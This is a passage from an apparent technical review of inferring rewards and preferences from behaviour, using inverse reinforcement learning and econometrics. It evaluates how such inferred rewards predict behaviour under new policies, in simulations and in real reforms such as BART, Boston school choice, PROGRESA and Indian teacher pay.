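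The table gives 100 times the loss in the worst of the 1,000 new regimes. In the uniformly diverse training sets, all pairs of regimes were about equally different in what they revealed about the reward. In the arbitrarily diverse sets, some regimes were very similar to the others and some were very different.

| Method | Training regimes observed | Loss, uniformly diverse set | Loss, arbitrarily diverse set |
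|---|---|---|---|
| **IRL, most informative regime chosen each time** | Several | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| **IRL, each regime in turn** | Several | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| **Imitation designed for varying dynamics (RIME)** | Several | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| **Plain imitation** | One | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| **IRL** | One | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| **GAIL** | One | 26.62 | 96.06 |

With demonstrations from only one regime, IRL did worse than plain imitation, with a loss about a fifth higher in both kinds of training set. Each method had 10,000 observed choices to learn from, so a shortage of data is probably not the main reason. A single regime leaves part of the reward undetermined, and IRL in effect sets that part to zero. An agent that optimises the resulting reward under new dynamics can go badly wrong, while an agent that copies the expert at least repeats behaviour that was sensible under the dynamics the expert faced.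 Inferring household preferences from surveys conducted under a single set of rules carries the same risk.

Observing several regimes reduced IRL's loss from 18.18 to about 3 in the uniformly diverse sets, below that of RIME, which also learned from several regimes. The improvement was much smaller in the arbitrarily diverse sets if the expert demonstrated in each regime in turn, because many demonstrations repeated what others had already shown. IRL's loss in that case was 19.59, almost the same as the 20.01 for plain imitation of an expert in one regime.

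Choosing the most informative regime for each demonstration reduced the loss to 12.63. The method favoured regimes that closely resembled the rest of the set, and also the one least like the others. An earlier method for choosing regimes, by Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues, had a loss of 16.52 and needed far more computation.

Villin and colleagues also built sets in which all ten regimes revealed the same information about the reward. All the methods did about equally well on these regimes, so imitation, which is much simpler, is a reasonable choice for small changes of this kind.

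The comparison may understate what imitation can do, because Villin and colleagues tested only copied decision rules that did not take the regime as an input. Rawat and Rust point out that a model without preferences can predict some effects of a policy if the policy has varied enough in the past to serve as an input to the model. For example, a decision rule that takes the tax rate as an input could be fitted to household behaviour at 20, 30 and 40 per cent and give a sensible prediction for 35.

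The scores also measure how much reward an agent loses, not how accurately it predicts the expert's actions. As the deposit insurance example showed, the loss can be small even when the error in predicted behaviour is large, and the reported results do not include that error.

In another experiment, the expert moved through mazes of 49 cells and earned rewards by waiting at any of three goals. The 100 available mazes had the same goals but different walls. When the IRL algorithm chose the maze for each demonstration, it needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that it reached after 100 when the expert went through the mazes in turn. This is a weaker test of transfer than the experiment with unseen regimes, because the scores come from the same 100 mazes that were available for demonstrations.

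The method often chose mazes in which walls cut the expert off from every goal. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that all the cells it could reach were worth the same. Observing people under conditions where they cannot get what they want may similarly help show what else they care about.

Economists can seldom choose the next regime after seeing how people behaved in the last one, but they may be able to plan a series of pilot schemes in advance. Villin and colleagues tested a version of their method that picks all the regimes before observing any behaviour. In the random environments, it did nearly as well as choosing one regime at a time. In the mazes, it did worse than taking each maze in turn. The value of planning ahead therefore seems to depend heavily on the setting.

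### Inferring the reward and the new behaviour together

Hao and colleagues used a simulator of treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, to compare their joint method with the usual two separate steps. The simulator has 128 patient states. In each state, a simulated doctor chooses any combination of antibiotics, ventilation and drugs that raise blood pressure, which gives eight possible actions.

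The expert treated patients under the simulator's original dynamics. Hao and colleagues then altered the dynamics, shifting on average 1.5 per cent of the probability between possible next states, and raised the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.975. The smallest sample contained 2,500 episodes of expert treatment under the original dynamics and 25,000 episodes showing how patients responded to treatment under the altered dynamics. Each episode lasted 20 steps. The table gives averages over 100 runs with this sample, at the setting where the new agent's choices were least random.

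| | Separate estimation | Joint estimation |
|---|---|---|
| **Squared error in the values of states** | 83.4 | 6.7 |
| **Squared error in the values of actions** | 5.41 | 3.17 |
| **Squared error in the inferred reward** | 5.63 | 4.76 |
| **Loss from the new agent's decisions** | 0.171 | 0.168 |

Joint estimation reduced the error in state values by 92 per cent but reduced the loss from the agent's decisions by less than 2 per cent. Decisions depend on how the actions in a state compare, and both methods led to nearly the same choices. Almost all of the error in state values came from misjudging how much the chosen actions were worth. In a case like this, joint estimation would help little if a modeller only wants to predict behaviour, but it could help a great deal if the values are used to measure welfare.

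The advantage of joint estimation shrank as the number of expert episodes grew. It persisted when Hao and colleagues altered the dynamics more strongly, shifting an average of 8.8 per cent of the probability.

An agent could perform well in the new regime even when the method had inferred the reward inaccurately. Another version of joint estimation started from the separate estimates and then corrected both parts together. The loss from the agent's decisions was again 0.168, but the squared error in the inferred reward was 18.6, more than three times as large as with separate estimation. This happened because of a large error in the estimated value of giving no treatment, which the method uses as the baseline for every other reward.

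Hao and colleagues did not include an imitation method, so their experiment does not show whether inferring a reward was worthwhile. They also scored the agents by the reward that an analyst with unlimited data would infer after choosing a normalisation, not by the simulated patients' outcomes.

The difference matters because the simulator's reward depends on the state the patient reaches next. It is 1 when the patient is well enough to go home and −1 when at least two vital signs are abnormal. The inferred reward depends on the patient's present state and treatment, so it includes the average immediate result of each treatment under the old dynamics. If antibiotics became less effective in the new regime, this reward would still include their old immediate benefit. The fixed default penalty in the credit-record example has the same defect. An agent could have no loss by this measure and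 still choose the wrong treatment.

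## Tests on people before and after a change of policy

An analyst can test a reward inferred from people's behaviour under one policy by using it to predict their behaviour under another, then comparing the prediction with what they do. Unlike researchers working with artificial agents, the analyst cannot compare the inferred reward with the true one.

### What a fair test needs

The analyst should make the prediction using only data from the old policy and publish it before anyone knows the outcome. A model can come close to the truth merely because the reform had little effect, so the analyst should also compare its prediction with a simpler forecast, such as no change. It also helps to know the model's error in a year without a reform, since some error comes from ordinary changes between years.

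Randomised experiments are a convenient way to run this test. Researchers randomly assign people to a treatment group, which gets a new policy, or a control group, which doesn't. They infer the reward from one group and use it to predict the other group's behaviour. Todd and Wolpin explain in *The Best of Both Worlds* (2023) that the two groups want the same things on average before the experiment, so a failed prediction points to a fault in the model. But the policy itself could change what people want.

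It also matters which group the analyst uses to infer the reward. If people feel ashamed to claim a welfare benefit, the analyst can't learn how strong that shame is from people who were never offered the benefit. The analyst would have to infer the reward from the treatment group and use it to predict how the control group behaves.

### A new railway and new school choices

The economist Daniel McFadden ran an early test of this kind on BART, the electric railway around San Francisco. Before it opened, his team surveyed commuters, inferred how they weighed features of a journey such as its cost and duration, and used these weights to predict how many would take the train. In 1975, after BART had opened, the team interviewed the same people again. *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* (McFadden, 2002) gives the results for journeys to work.

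| | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| **BART** | 6.3% | 6.2% |
| **Bus** | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| **Carpool** | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| **Driving alone** | 55.8% | 59.9% |

The official forecast for BART was about 15 per cent. McFadden admits, however, that his team was partly "right for the wrong reasons". It overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport and how many would take the bus. These errors seem to have cancelled out in the figure for BART, but they might not have for a railway with stations further apart.

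In 2014, Boston changed which public schools each family could apply to. Pathak and Shi (2018), in *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?*, inferred families' preferences from applications under the old rules and published their forecasts before families applied under the new ones. They knew of no other study since BART that had published such forecasts before a reform and then checked them. For a typical applicant to the first of Boston's two main kindergarten years, the reform removed sixteen options, kept nine and added three. Forecasting should be fairly easy here because the reform mostly removed options, and people's earlier choices usually reveal enough to predict what they do when some options disappear. Boston's method of assigning places also gives families no reason to misstate their preferences.

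Pathak and Shi compared their preference model with a simple rule, in which families choose schools with better test results and, among similar schools, the nearest. They used both to forecast how far children would travel, how many would get no place, and what chance children in each neighbourhood had of getting into better schools. The preference model did better than the rule in the first kindergarten year. In the second, the rule did about as well, and slightly better on two of the three outcomes.

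Pathak and Shi's original forecasts went wrong mainly because they mispredicted who would apply, rather than because of the preferences they inferred. More children than expected stayed on from the first year, and fewer new ones applied. Another office had also changed the language test that decides who can enter programmes for English learners. When Pathak and Shi replaced their forecast of who would apply with the actual applicants, the preference model did better overall in both years. Inferring the preferences again from applications under the new rules hardly improved it further.

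The estimated preferences shifted by statistically significant amounts, but too little to matter for these forecasts. Preferences therefore don't have to be constant to be useful. However, the test covers only one year, and the model's forecast intervals were too narrow even in a trial forecast for the previous year, when the rules stayed the same. Only about 70 per cent of outcomes in that trial fell within the 95 per cent intervals.

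### A school subsidy in Mexico

In 1997, Mexico began paying poor rural families to keep their children in school, under a programme called PROGRESA. The payments, most of which depended on attendance, came to about a quarter of an average family's income. The government first ran an experiment in 506 villages and randomly chose 320 of them to receive the programme.

*Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model* (Todd and Wolpin, 2003) used this experiment to test a model of family decisions. The working paper became *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (2006). In the model, a couple decides each year whether to have another child and whether each existing child goes to school, works or stays at home. The reward depends on consumption, the number of children, their schooling and their time at home. The model has three types of family, which value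 these things differently.

Todd and Wolpin inferred the reward only from families that had not received the subsidy for school attendance. A child who goes to school gives up a wage, and wages varied between children and places. In the model, a subsidy of 100 pesos has the same effect as raising the family's other income by 100 pesos and cutting the working child's wage by 100 pesos. The model can therefore predict families' response to a subsidy from their responses to different wages.

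For children aged 12 to 15 in villages with the subsidy, Todd and Wolpin's model predicted attendance rates within one percentage point of the actual rates, which were around 75 per cent. The comparison used 223 girls and 262 boys, so the observed rate for girls has a standard error of about 3 points, and even a perfect model would usually miss by more than theirs did.

Most of these children would have gone to school anyway, so predicting the effect of the subsidy is harder than predicting attendance. The measured effect for girls was between 7.9 and 10.3 percentage points, depending on the method of comparison. The model's predictions were within this range or slightly below it. The model predicted effects of similar size for boys, but the measured effects were smaller and mostly not statistically significant. The smaller effects may be partly due to chance, because the test included only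 families without land, and in the full sample the effects for boys were about as large as those for girls.

The model was least accurate for children who had fallen behind but had finished primary school. It overpredicted their attendance by 7.2 points for girls and 8.4 points for boys. The government most needed a good prediction for these children, because they were deciding whether to go on to secondary school, for which the programme paid most.

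The prediction also assumes that parents value a peso of subsidy as much as a peso their child earns. Orazio Attanasio, Costas Meghir and Ana Santiago dropped this assumption in another model of the same programme. To do so, they had to infer the reward partly from families that received the subsidy, so they could no longer use those families as a test.

### Teachers' attendance in India

The Indian charity Seva Mandir wanted to reduce teacher absence in its village schools. In 60 of 120 schools, chosen at random, teachers proved their attendance with dated photographs, and their pay rose with each day they worked beyond ten in a month. Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2012) report in *Incentives Work* that absence fell by 21 percentage points relative to the other schools.

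They also inferred a reward from the treated teachers, who decided each morning whether the extra pay at the end of the month was worth giving up a free day. They then predicted how often teachers in the control group, whose pay did not depend on attendance, would work. Their simplest model assumes that all teachers have the same reward and that what happens on one day doesn't affect the next. It predicted that treated teachers would work 17.23 days a month, close to the actual 17.16. For the control group, it predicted 1.31 days, but those teachers worked 12.9.

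A more complicated model predicted 12.9 days for the control group as well. It had two types of teacher and allowed for circumstances, such as illness, that last several days. Most teachers in the model prefer to work on an average day even without extra pay. Duflo and colleagues compared eight models and used the control group to help choose among them, so this success is weaker evidence for the model.

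Seva Mandir provided a cleaner test when it changed the pay scheme after Duflo and colleagues had estimated the first version of their model. From December 2006, the minimum payment covered the first 12 days instead of 10, and each further day paid 70 rupees. Average attendance rose from 17.16 to 17.39 days. The four preferred models predicted averages between 17.8 and 20.2 days. A forecast of no change would have been closer to the actual average than any of the four, though Duflo and colleagues consider the result good. Their main model predicted the spread of attendance between teachers fairly well.

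### Pensions, job subsidies and food

Other tests have given mixed results. In 1982, a company offered its older employees a bonus to retire. Robin Lumsdaine, James Stock and David Wise used data on departures from before the offer to predict who would accept it. According to Todd and Wolpin's 2003 paper, a model of workers planning ahead predicted departures better than a statistical model without preferences.

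A Canadian experiment offered long-term welfare recipients up to three years of extra income if they found full-time work within a year. Jeremy Lise, Shannon Seitz and Jeffrey Smith fitted a model of job search to the control group and predicted how many people in the treatment group would move from welfare to work. According to Todd and Wolpin's 2023 survey, the prediction was accurate in British Columbia but too high in New Brunswick. When Lise and colleagues refitted the model to data from both groups, its parameters changed only for New Brunswick.

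The survey also describes a failed prediction from the cities to which Mexico later extended its payments. Manuela Angelucci and Attanasio estimated how households divide their spending as they grow richer. Their model predicted that the share spent on food would fall, but it rose. They suspected this happened because the government made the payments to women. A couple's spending depends on how much influence each partner has, and the payments may have given women more say. The estimates for households headed by single women were the same before and after the programme, which is consistent with this explanation. A simulation that gives each household a single reward would make the same mistake, even if every adult's preferences were stable.

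These studies used econometric methods, and there is much less evidence from applications of IRL to people. The Google Maps study found that rewards inferred in one region predicted routes less well elsewhere, but it did not compare drivers before and after a new road or toll. The study of serial fiction simulated other prices but did not test them on readers. Since IRL and econometrics share the same basic equations, the results in Boston and Mexico provide some evidence for inferred rewards with a few well-chosen terms, but little evidence about rewards represented by a neural network with millions of parameters.

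### Parameters that drift with policy

Macroeconomic models often represent all households by a single household, called the representative agent. Chang, Kim and Schorfheide (2013), in *Labor-Market Heterogeneity, Aggregation, and Policy (In)variance of DSGE Model Parameters*, tested whether the preferences inferred for this agent stay the same when taxes and spending change. They simulated an economy of many different households whose preferences never changed, then fitted a representative-agent model to the aggregate data. The inferred preferences changed with fiscal policy, and the errors in predictions based on them were large compared with the model's estimated uncertainty.

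For example, suppose 100 people can each earn 100 a day, and each works only if their pay after tax exceeds their personal cost of working. That cost is 50 for 60 of them, 75 for 30 and 95 for the other 10.

| Daily pay after tax | People working |
|---|---|
| 100 | 100 |
| 90 | 90 |
| 80 | 90 |
| 70 | 60 |

An analyst who treats these people as one average worker would conclude that the worker responds strongly to the first tax rise, ignores the second and responds very strongly to the third. The response varies because people have different costs, not because anyone's preferences have changed. An agent-based model can avoid this error by giving agents different rewards, but only if the analyst can infer how the rewards differ.

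Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez (2007), in *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?*, looked for similar drift in US data by estimating a standard macroeconomic model with parameters that could change over time. The central bank's behaviour changed, and so did the parameters that describe how often firms and households adjust prices and wages. The changes in price-setting were related to inflation, which suggests that firms adjust prices more readily when delay is costly. The standard model treats the frequency of adjustment as fixed although it is partly a decision, so the drift is not evidence that people's tastes changed. Modelling a default penalty as fixed when it actually depends on the law is the same mistake.

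### Values that depend on the other options

Laboratory experiments raise a deeper problem, because the value people attach to an option can depend on what else was available when they learned about it. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2021), Bavard, Rustichini and Palminteri asked 800 people to learn by trial and error which symbol in each pair gave more points. In one pair, the better symbol gave 10 points 75% of the time and the worse one 25% of the time. The other pair had the same probabilities but gave 1 point instead of 10.

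The researchers then offered symbols from different pairs together. The worse symbol from the 10-point pair is worth 2.5 points on average, and the better one from the 1-point pair is worth 0.75. Even so, people tended to choose the one worth 0.75. They seem to have learned each payment $r$ relative to the range in its original pair:

$$\text{value}=\frac{r-r_{\min}}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}$$

On this scale, 10 points in one pair and 1 point in the other both count as 1, so the symbols have average values of 0.25 and 0.75. Making the task easier to learn made these errors more common.

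An analyst who saw only the original pairs could easily infer the wrong reward. If people adapted completely to each range, they would prefer the better symbol equally strongly in both pairs, although it is worth 5 points more in one and only 0.5 more in the other. The analyst would then infer that a point is ten times as rewarding in the 1-point pair, and these inferred rewards would not predict choices between symbols from different pairs.

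In *The Interpretation of Computational Model Parameters Depends on the Context*, Eckstein and colleagues (2022) had 291 people aged 8 to 30 do three learning tasks in one session, and fitted a reinforcement learning model to each task. People whose choices were noisy in one task tended to make noisy choices in the others, though the method could have detected greater consistency. How fast people learned and forgot in one task did not predict how fast they did so in another.

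These parameters describe how people learn rather than what they want, but they can still make a prediction wrong. An analyst can infer rewards from choices only relative to the amount of noise. In the earlier saving example, households with an advantage of 0.8 from saving saved 69 per cent of the time. If choices in a new regime were twice as noisy, the same advantage would lead them to save only 60 per cent of the time, and an analyst might mistakenly think that they valued saving less than before.

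Choosing between abstract symbols is very different from deciding whether to send a child to school. McFadden writes that context sways perceptions most when the options are unfamiliar or involve probabilities, and that people often develop habits that protect them from serious mistakes. Context can still matter in important decisions. Christian Belzil and colleagues inferred how much high-school students valued financial aid from what they said about going to college, then offered the same students real choices between cash and future aid. According to Todd and Wolpin's survey, the two valuations were inconsistent.

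### Why a prediction failed

When a prediction fails, refitting the model to the new data can change its parameters even if people's preferences have stayed the same. A wrong formula, mistaken beliefs or hidden differences between people can all cause this.

The saving example shows how hard these are to tell apart. An analyst who has inferred the nest-egg reward (1 for spending now, 2 for having savings next period) predicts that 47.5 per cent of households will save once savings survive only half the time. Suppose that 56.5 per cent actually do. At least four explanations fit:

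- **Preferences changed.** The reform frightened households, and having savings is now worth 2.8 to them.
- **The reward was wrong from the start.** Having savings was always worth 1.2, and spending was only 0.28 better than the act of saving.
- **Beliefs are wrong.** Households have the nest-egg reward but think that savings survive 70 per cent of the time.
- **The average hides differences.** About 42 per cent of households have the thrift reward, which makes them save as much as before, and the rest have the nest-egg reward.

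All four also fit the 69.0 per cent who saved before the reform, so more data on average saving in these two regimes would not help tell them apart, but other kinds of evidence would.

| Explanation | Saving rate if households learn the true risk | Saving rate if savings become safe again | Do some households keep saving more than others after the reform? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Preferences changed** | 56.5% | 82.1% | No |
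| **Reward was wrong** | 56.5% | 69.0% | No |
| **Beliefs are wrong** | 47.5% | 69.0% | No |
| **Average hides differences** | 56.5% | 69.0% | Yes |

Reversing the reform can reveal a lasting change in preferences. Telling a random half of households the true risk tests the effect of their beliefs, and asking households what risk they expect is a cheaper alternative. Following the same households over time shows whether they differ from one another. If none of these tests explains the error, the most likely cause is the formula itself, and varying the risk over several levels would help to correct it.

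In real cases, several explanations can be true at once. In Chile, an experiment guaranteed university places to the top 15 per cent of students in certain schools, and high-school students responded by studying less. Michela Tincani and colleagues attribute part of this to students' mistaken beliefs about where they ranked. A researcher whose model assumed correct beliefs might have concluded that the offer made students dislike studying. Families in the Mexican control villages might also have changed their behaviour in advance if they had expected to receive the subsidy later. Todd and Wolpin looked for signs of this by checking whether their model fitted worse once the programme had begun elsewhere, and found none.

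The evidence from people points more often to faulty models than to changed preferences. The teachers in India had been assigned to their groups at random, and a model that allowed teachers to vary more corrected most of the error. Angelucci and Attanasio traced their model's failure to the balance of power within couples, and in Boston the number of applicants was the main cause of the error. None of these studies rules out some change in preferences, and New Brunswick remains hard to explain. Lise and colleagues could match the data there by assuming that looking for work takes more effort than in British Columbia, but they made this adjustment after the fact, so the match does not test their model.

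### Whether published tests favour successes

A researcher who can see the outcome can try many models and report only the one that matches. If eight models each had an independent one-in-five chance of matching by luck, the chance that at least one matched would be 83 per cent. Pathak and Shi add that knowing roughly what happened can unconsciously influence a researcher's decisions. Duflo and colleagues did report all eight of their models, including the ones that failed badly.

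The usual protection is to set part of the data aside. *To Hold Out or Not to Hold Out*, by Frank Schorfheide and Kenneth Wolpin, examines when this makes sense. Withholding data can be worthwhile when researchers adjust their models to fit the data they have; otherwise it only wastes information. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a government gets the most reliable advice by giving modellers data on only the treatment group or only the control group. But this works only if someone other than the modellers holds the remaining data. Todd and Wolpin had access to the Mexican data throughout, so readers have to trust that the results for subsidised families did not influence the model.

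Researchers do publish some failed predictions. Pathak and Shi cite a study by Craig Peters in which simulations of airline mergers did not accurately predict ticket prices, alongside one by Sanjog Misra and Harikesh Nair in which a new pay scheme worked as their model had predicted. But the published failures in Boston and urban Mexico came with a plausible explanation, and unexplained failures are probably harder to publish. Inferred preferences are therefore likely to look more reliable in published studies than they are, but nobody can say by how much without knowing how many tests researchers began and abandoned.

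## Inferred rewards inside multi-agent simulations

The studies in Boston, Mexico and India used inferred preferences to predict how individual families or teachers would respond to a reform. In a simulated economy, thousands of agents would act on an inferred reward at the same time and change one another's circumstances. In a project at Oxford, Lickel plans to simulate households in a crisis this way.

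### The Oxford proposal

Lickel's plan runs as follows:

1. Start from an established model of an economy in crisis, with households, firms, banks and a government.
2. Turn the households into learning agents. Each observes its income, wealth, debt, housing and the prices it faces. It decides how much to spend, save, borrow and repay, and whether to change its investments or housing.
3. Infer the households' reward from the European Central Bank's household survey with AIRL, the adversarial method that tries to separate the reward from the dynamics.
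4. Put the inferred reward into the model and hold it fixed.
5. Simulate different crises and policies by changing only shocks, prices, constraints and policy rules, and compare the effects on different groups of households.

Every scenario uses the same reward, so a difference between two scenarios cannot come from a change in what households want. This is a clear improvement on adjusting the agents separately for each scenario. But the shared reward could still be wrong, which would distort every scenario.

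Lickel's poster and slides from January 2026 report no results. In the poster, Lickel names the model by Brusatin and colleagues as a possible starting point, but would have to add a government and learning households to it before comparing a transfer with a moratorium.

The first of the poster's three reasons for choosing AIRL is that its rewards should transfer to new regimes. AIRL's guarantee of transfer requires a reward that depends only on the state and an environment without randomness. Lickel's model meets neither condition, because its reward also depends on the household's action and households lose jobs unpredictably.

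The second reason is that AIRL suits interacting agents. The original method infers a single agent's reward, but Lickel also cites a multi-agent version by Yu, Song and Ermon.

The third reason is that AIRL does not need the dynamics as an explicit list of probabilities. It still needs an environment in which a simulated household can try actions and see the results, presumably the macroeconomic model here. Errors in that model would affect the inferred reward. For example, if loans were easier to get in the model than in reality, simulated households would borrow more than real ones, and AIRL would compensate by inferring a dislike of debt that real households don't have.

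The effect of a fixed transfer should still be relatively easy to predict if the data show how much households value extra money. A moratorium changes the consequences of not paying, so predicting its effect usually depends on parts of the reward that AIRL may get wrong.

### What the household survey records

The ECB's *Household Finance and Consumption Survey* only partly meets IRL's need for data that follow the same households over time. Its 2023 wave covers almost 90,000 households in 22 countries, and 13 of these countries re-interview some households in later waves. Households from earlier waves made up 75 per cent of those contacted in the Netherlands, 55 per cent in France, 38 per cent in Germany and 16 per cent in Belgium. Austria, Greece, Portugal and six other countries had none.

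The waves are also far apart, with reference years of 2010, 2014, 2017, 2021 and 2023. A household that lost an income in 2021, used up its savings, missed several mortgage payments and recovered by 2023 could look almost the same in both interviews. Yet decisions to spend savings or miss payments are what a model of a debt crisis most needs to explain. Changes in wealth between interviews are hard to interpret because they combine a household's saving with changes in house and share prices.

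Some of the recorded choices were not made by the household they are attributed to. Finland takes most of its consumption figures from a separate budget survey and matches them to similar households. In every country, statisticians fill in missing answers with estimates. An IRL method that treated these figures as choices would partly infer the statisticians' assumptions. The timing of the data can also mislead, because most countries record assets on the day of the interview but income for the previous calendar year.

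An important advantage of the survey is that it covers several regimes, which could help to identify the reward. Taxes and bankruptcy laws differ between its countries, and interest rates rose sharply between its last two waves. Residents of different countries may want different things, but some households were interviewed in both 2021 and 2023, and comparing their answers across the two years partly avoids this problem.

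Lickel could also test the reward by inferring it from data up to 2021, using it to predict these households' savings and debts in 2023, and comparing the predictions with a forecast of no change. The plan mentions stress tests of policies but no such test. Even if the predictions were good, the test would not cover missed payments and temporary loans between the interviews.

### Inference from simulated behaviour

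At least four projects have combined inverse reinforcement learning with an agent-based model. *Agent-Based Model Construction Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Rucker and colleagues, 2017) rebuilt a model of social segregation from its agents' behaviour. *Discovering Individual Rewards in Collective Behavior through Inverse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wälchli, Weber and Koumoutsakos, 2023) inferred a reward for fish swimming in a school. *Identifying Correlates of Emergent Behaviors in Agent-Based Simulation Models* (Dadgostari, Swarup and colleagues, 2022) studied behaviour in the epidemic simulator BESSIE. *Agents Trusting Agents?* (Aguilera, Curto and colleagues, 2025) simulated health care for homeless people in Barcelona.

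| | Source of the behaviour | What the researchers inferred | How they used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lee and colleagues** | 700 simulated agents | Rewards for three groups of agents | To derive decision rules for a new model |
| **Wälchli and colleagues** | 25 simulated fish | One reward for all the fish | To train new fish |
| **Dadgostari and colleagues** | 4,000 simulated residents | A separate reward for each resident | To predict residents' age, income and other attributes |
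| **Aguilera and colleagues** | Artificial decisions | The effect of trust on behaviour | To adjust a hand-designed reward |

None of the four projects inferred a reward from recorded behaviour of people or animals. IRL can be used this way, since other researchers have applied it to real pigeons and guppies.

In the segregation model, agents of two kinds move around a public space and talk to one another, and some talk longer to their own kind. Lee, Rucker and colleagues grouped the agents by behaviour, inferred rewards for each group and derived decision rules from those rewards. A new model using these rules reproduced the original well. Late in the run, its agents spent 86.3 per cent of their conversation time with their own kind, compared with 86.2 per cent in the original.

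The researchers then lengthened the agents' short steps in the new model, and segregation fell. They could have checked this prediction by making the same change in the original model, but report no such comparison. Even a match would have revealed little about goals, because neither set of agents could adapt. The original agents followed fixed rules, and the new ones followed rules derived before the change.

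The fish in the study by Wälchli and colleagues were also simulated, with a model that biologists and physicists have long used to describe schooling. New fish trained on the inferred reward learned to circle together as the original school did. The researchers first tested their method on three simulated robots with known rewards. Agents trained on the inferred rewards earned about 95 per cent of the best original score with two of the robots and 65 per cent with the third, which had more joints to control.

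*Inverse reinforcement learning for objective discovery in collective behavior of artificial swimmers* considers both individual and group rewards for four swimmers in a simulated fluid. The difference matters for predictions because a fish that swims behind another to save its own energy may behave like one that does so to save the group's energy, until one fish can gain at the others' expense.

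### Different rewards for agents with the same rule

The results from BESSIE are a reason for caution about reading an inferred reward as a description of what people want. The simulated residents, modelled on the population of Charlottesville, Virginia, spend 75 days in an epidemic. Before each activity they decide whether to go, wear a mask or keep their distance. The chance of each choice depends on what they saw at similar places, such as the share of people wearing masks. Dadgostari and colleagues inferred a reward with 440 weights for each resident and tested whether a standard classification program could predict the resident's attributes from the weights.

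In one version of the simulation, every resident followed the same decision rule, which did not use age or income. The program could still predict age and income from the rewards, much better than from the raw records of behaviour.

| Attribute | Correct predictions from raw behaviour | Correct predictions from inferred rewards |
|---|---|---|
| **Age group** | 41% | 79% |
| **Household size** | 64% | 81% |
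| **Type of employment** | 54% | 73% |
| **Income level** | 52% | 72% |

Age and income affected where residents went and whom they met, and the inferred rewards reflected these differences in circumstances. The state includes the planned activity, so a weight on going to school, for instance, may be enough to identify a child. Dadgostari and colleagues count this as a success because they wanted to find out which attributes go with which behaviour. But a modeller who interpreted these rewards as preferences would conclude that old and young residents wanted different things, although they followed the same rule. The researchers did not put the rewards back into a simulation, so they did not test them under a new regime.

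### Trust in the Barcelona model

People in Barcelona have to register as residents to receive primary health care. Homeless people can register through social workers, but many distrust them. Aguilera and colleagues simulated a proposed law that would give homeless people care without registration. Their model places 8 or 16 homeless agents and 15 social workers on a grid of 49 squares.

Most of the reward is hand-designed. Agents gain 0.1 for restoring what the researchers call a capability, such as bodily health, lose 0.05 when deprived of one, and lose 1 if they end up in hospital. The researchers inferred only the weights that describe how an agent's history affects its willingness to talk to social workers. Lacking detailed data, they wrote a formula for this willingness, used it to generate artificial decisions, and inferred the weights from those decisions. They matched the artificial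 data to published statistics on homelessness, but this method cannot show whether the formula describes real people.

Aguilera and colleagues add the inferred weights to the reward through potential shaping because it should leave the best strategy unchanged. If it did, trust could affect how an agent learns but not what it does once fully trained. Yet they report that low-trust agents learned longer routes to recovery, probably because the potential depends on the action as well as the state. The part of the shaping that doesn't cancel then differs between first actions, which changes the agent's behaviour unless it corrects for this difference when it chooses.

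Under the proposed law, more agents recovered, and total costs fell because a hospital admission costs €1,000 and a primary care visit €30. This comparison covers two regimes, but only inside the simulation. The result follows largely from the set-up, in which care always improves health and the law removes the main obstacle to getting care.

### States' priorities in the COVID-19 pandemic

Real decisions do enter a simulation by Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021), in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*. It extends the AI Economist to the COVID-19 pandemic in the United States. The learning agents are the 50 states and Washington, D.C., which choose how strict their restrictions are. A federal government, also a learner, chooses how much money to send to residents. Each state maximises a weighted sum of a health index $H$, based on deaths,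 and an economic index $E$, based on output:

$$F=\alpha H+(1-\alpha)E$$

The researchers inferred each state's weight $\alpha$ from its actual restrictions in 2020. For each state, they ran the simulation with the actual restrictions, with the loosest possible and with the strictest possible. They scaled the indices so that the loosest restrictions gave $H=0$ and $E=1$, and the strictest gave $H=1$ and $E=0$. They then drew a curve, $E=(1-H)^x$, through these two extremes and the actual outcome, and chose the weight that makes the actual outcome the best point on the curve. This works out as

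$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}=\frac{x\,E}{1-H},\qquad x=\frac{\ln E}{\ln(1-H)}$$

For example, if a state's actual restrictions gave $H=0.6$ and $E=0.7$, its weight on health would be 0.41. If the simulation had put $E$ at 0.8, the weight would be 0.33, so an error in the economic part of the simulation changes the state's apparent priorities. If $H$ and $E$ add to less than 1, the curve bends the other way, and no weight makes the actual outcome the best one.

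The method assumes that each state chose the best restrictions available given its priorities, but the study's own results count against this. When Trott and colleagues trained the simulated states on the inferred weights, 33 of the 51 achieved higher welfare than under the actual policies, even though federal payments fell from $630 billion to an average of $35 billion. The simulated states were stricter at the start of the pandemic and relaxed restrictions sooner than the real states, whose decisions had supplied the weights.

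The learned policies also benefited from hindsight, because the researchers fitted the simulation to data from all of 2020, while governors in March 2020 knew little about how fast the virus spread or how restrictions would affect employment. A governor's mistaken forecast would therefore appear in the inferred weight as a different priority. Trott and colleagues say that real states' objectives are very hard to know, and that governments using such a tool should state their priorities first instead of inferring them afterwards.

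The results depended heavily on the weights. Quadrupling the federal government's weight on health relative to the economy raised average payments from $35 billion to $4.4 trillion. Giving the states a higher weight on health improved their health index and lowered their economic index. A higher federal weight on health tended to improve both indices for the states, because they received more money, but the cost of borrowing lowered the federal economic index.

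The learned policies also beat the actual ones when the researchers quadrupled the relative weight on health for the federal government or for the states. This is weak evidence that the learned policies are robust to the choice of weights, because the researchers retrained them for each set of weights while the actual policies stayed the same. It would be more useful to train the policies on one set of weights and score them on another.

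A hand-designed part of the states' reward matters as much as the inferred weights. The economic index uses the isoelastic curve with an exponent of 2, which the study doesn't estimate from the states' behaviour. If a federal payment raises a state's output from 80 to 90 per cent of its normal level, the value of a little more output falls by 21 per cent, so the state gives up jobs more readily to save lives. If the index were linear, federal money would have no effect on the states' restrictions.

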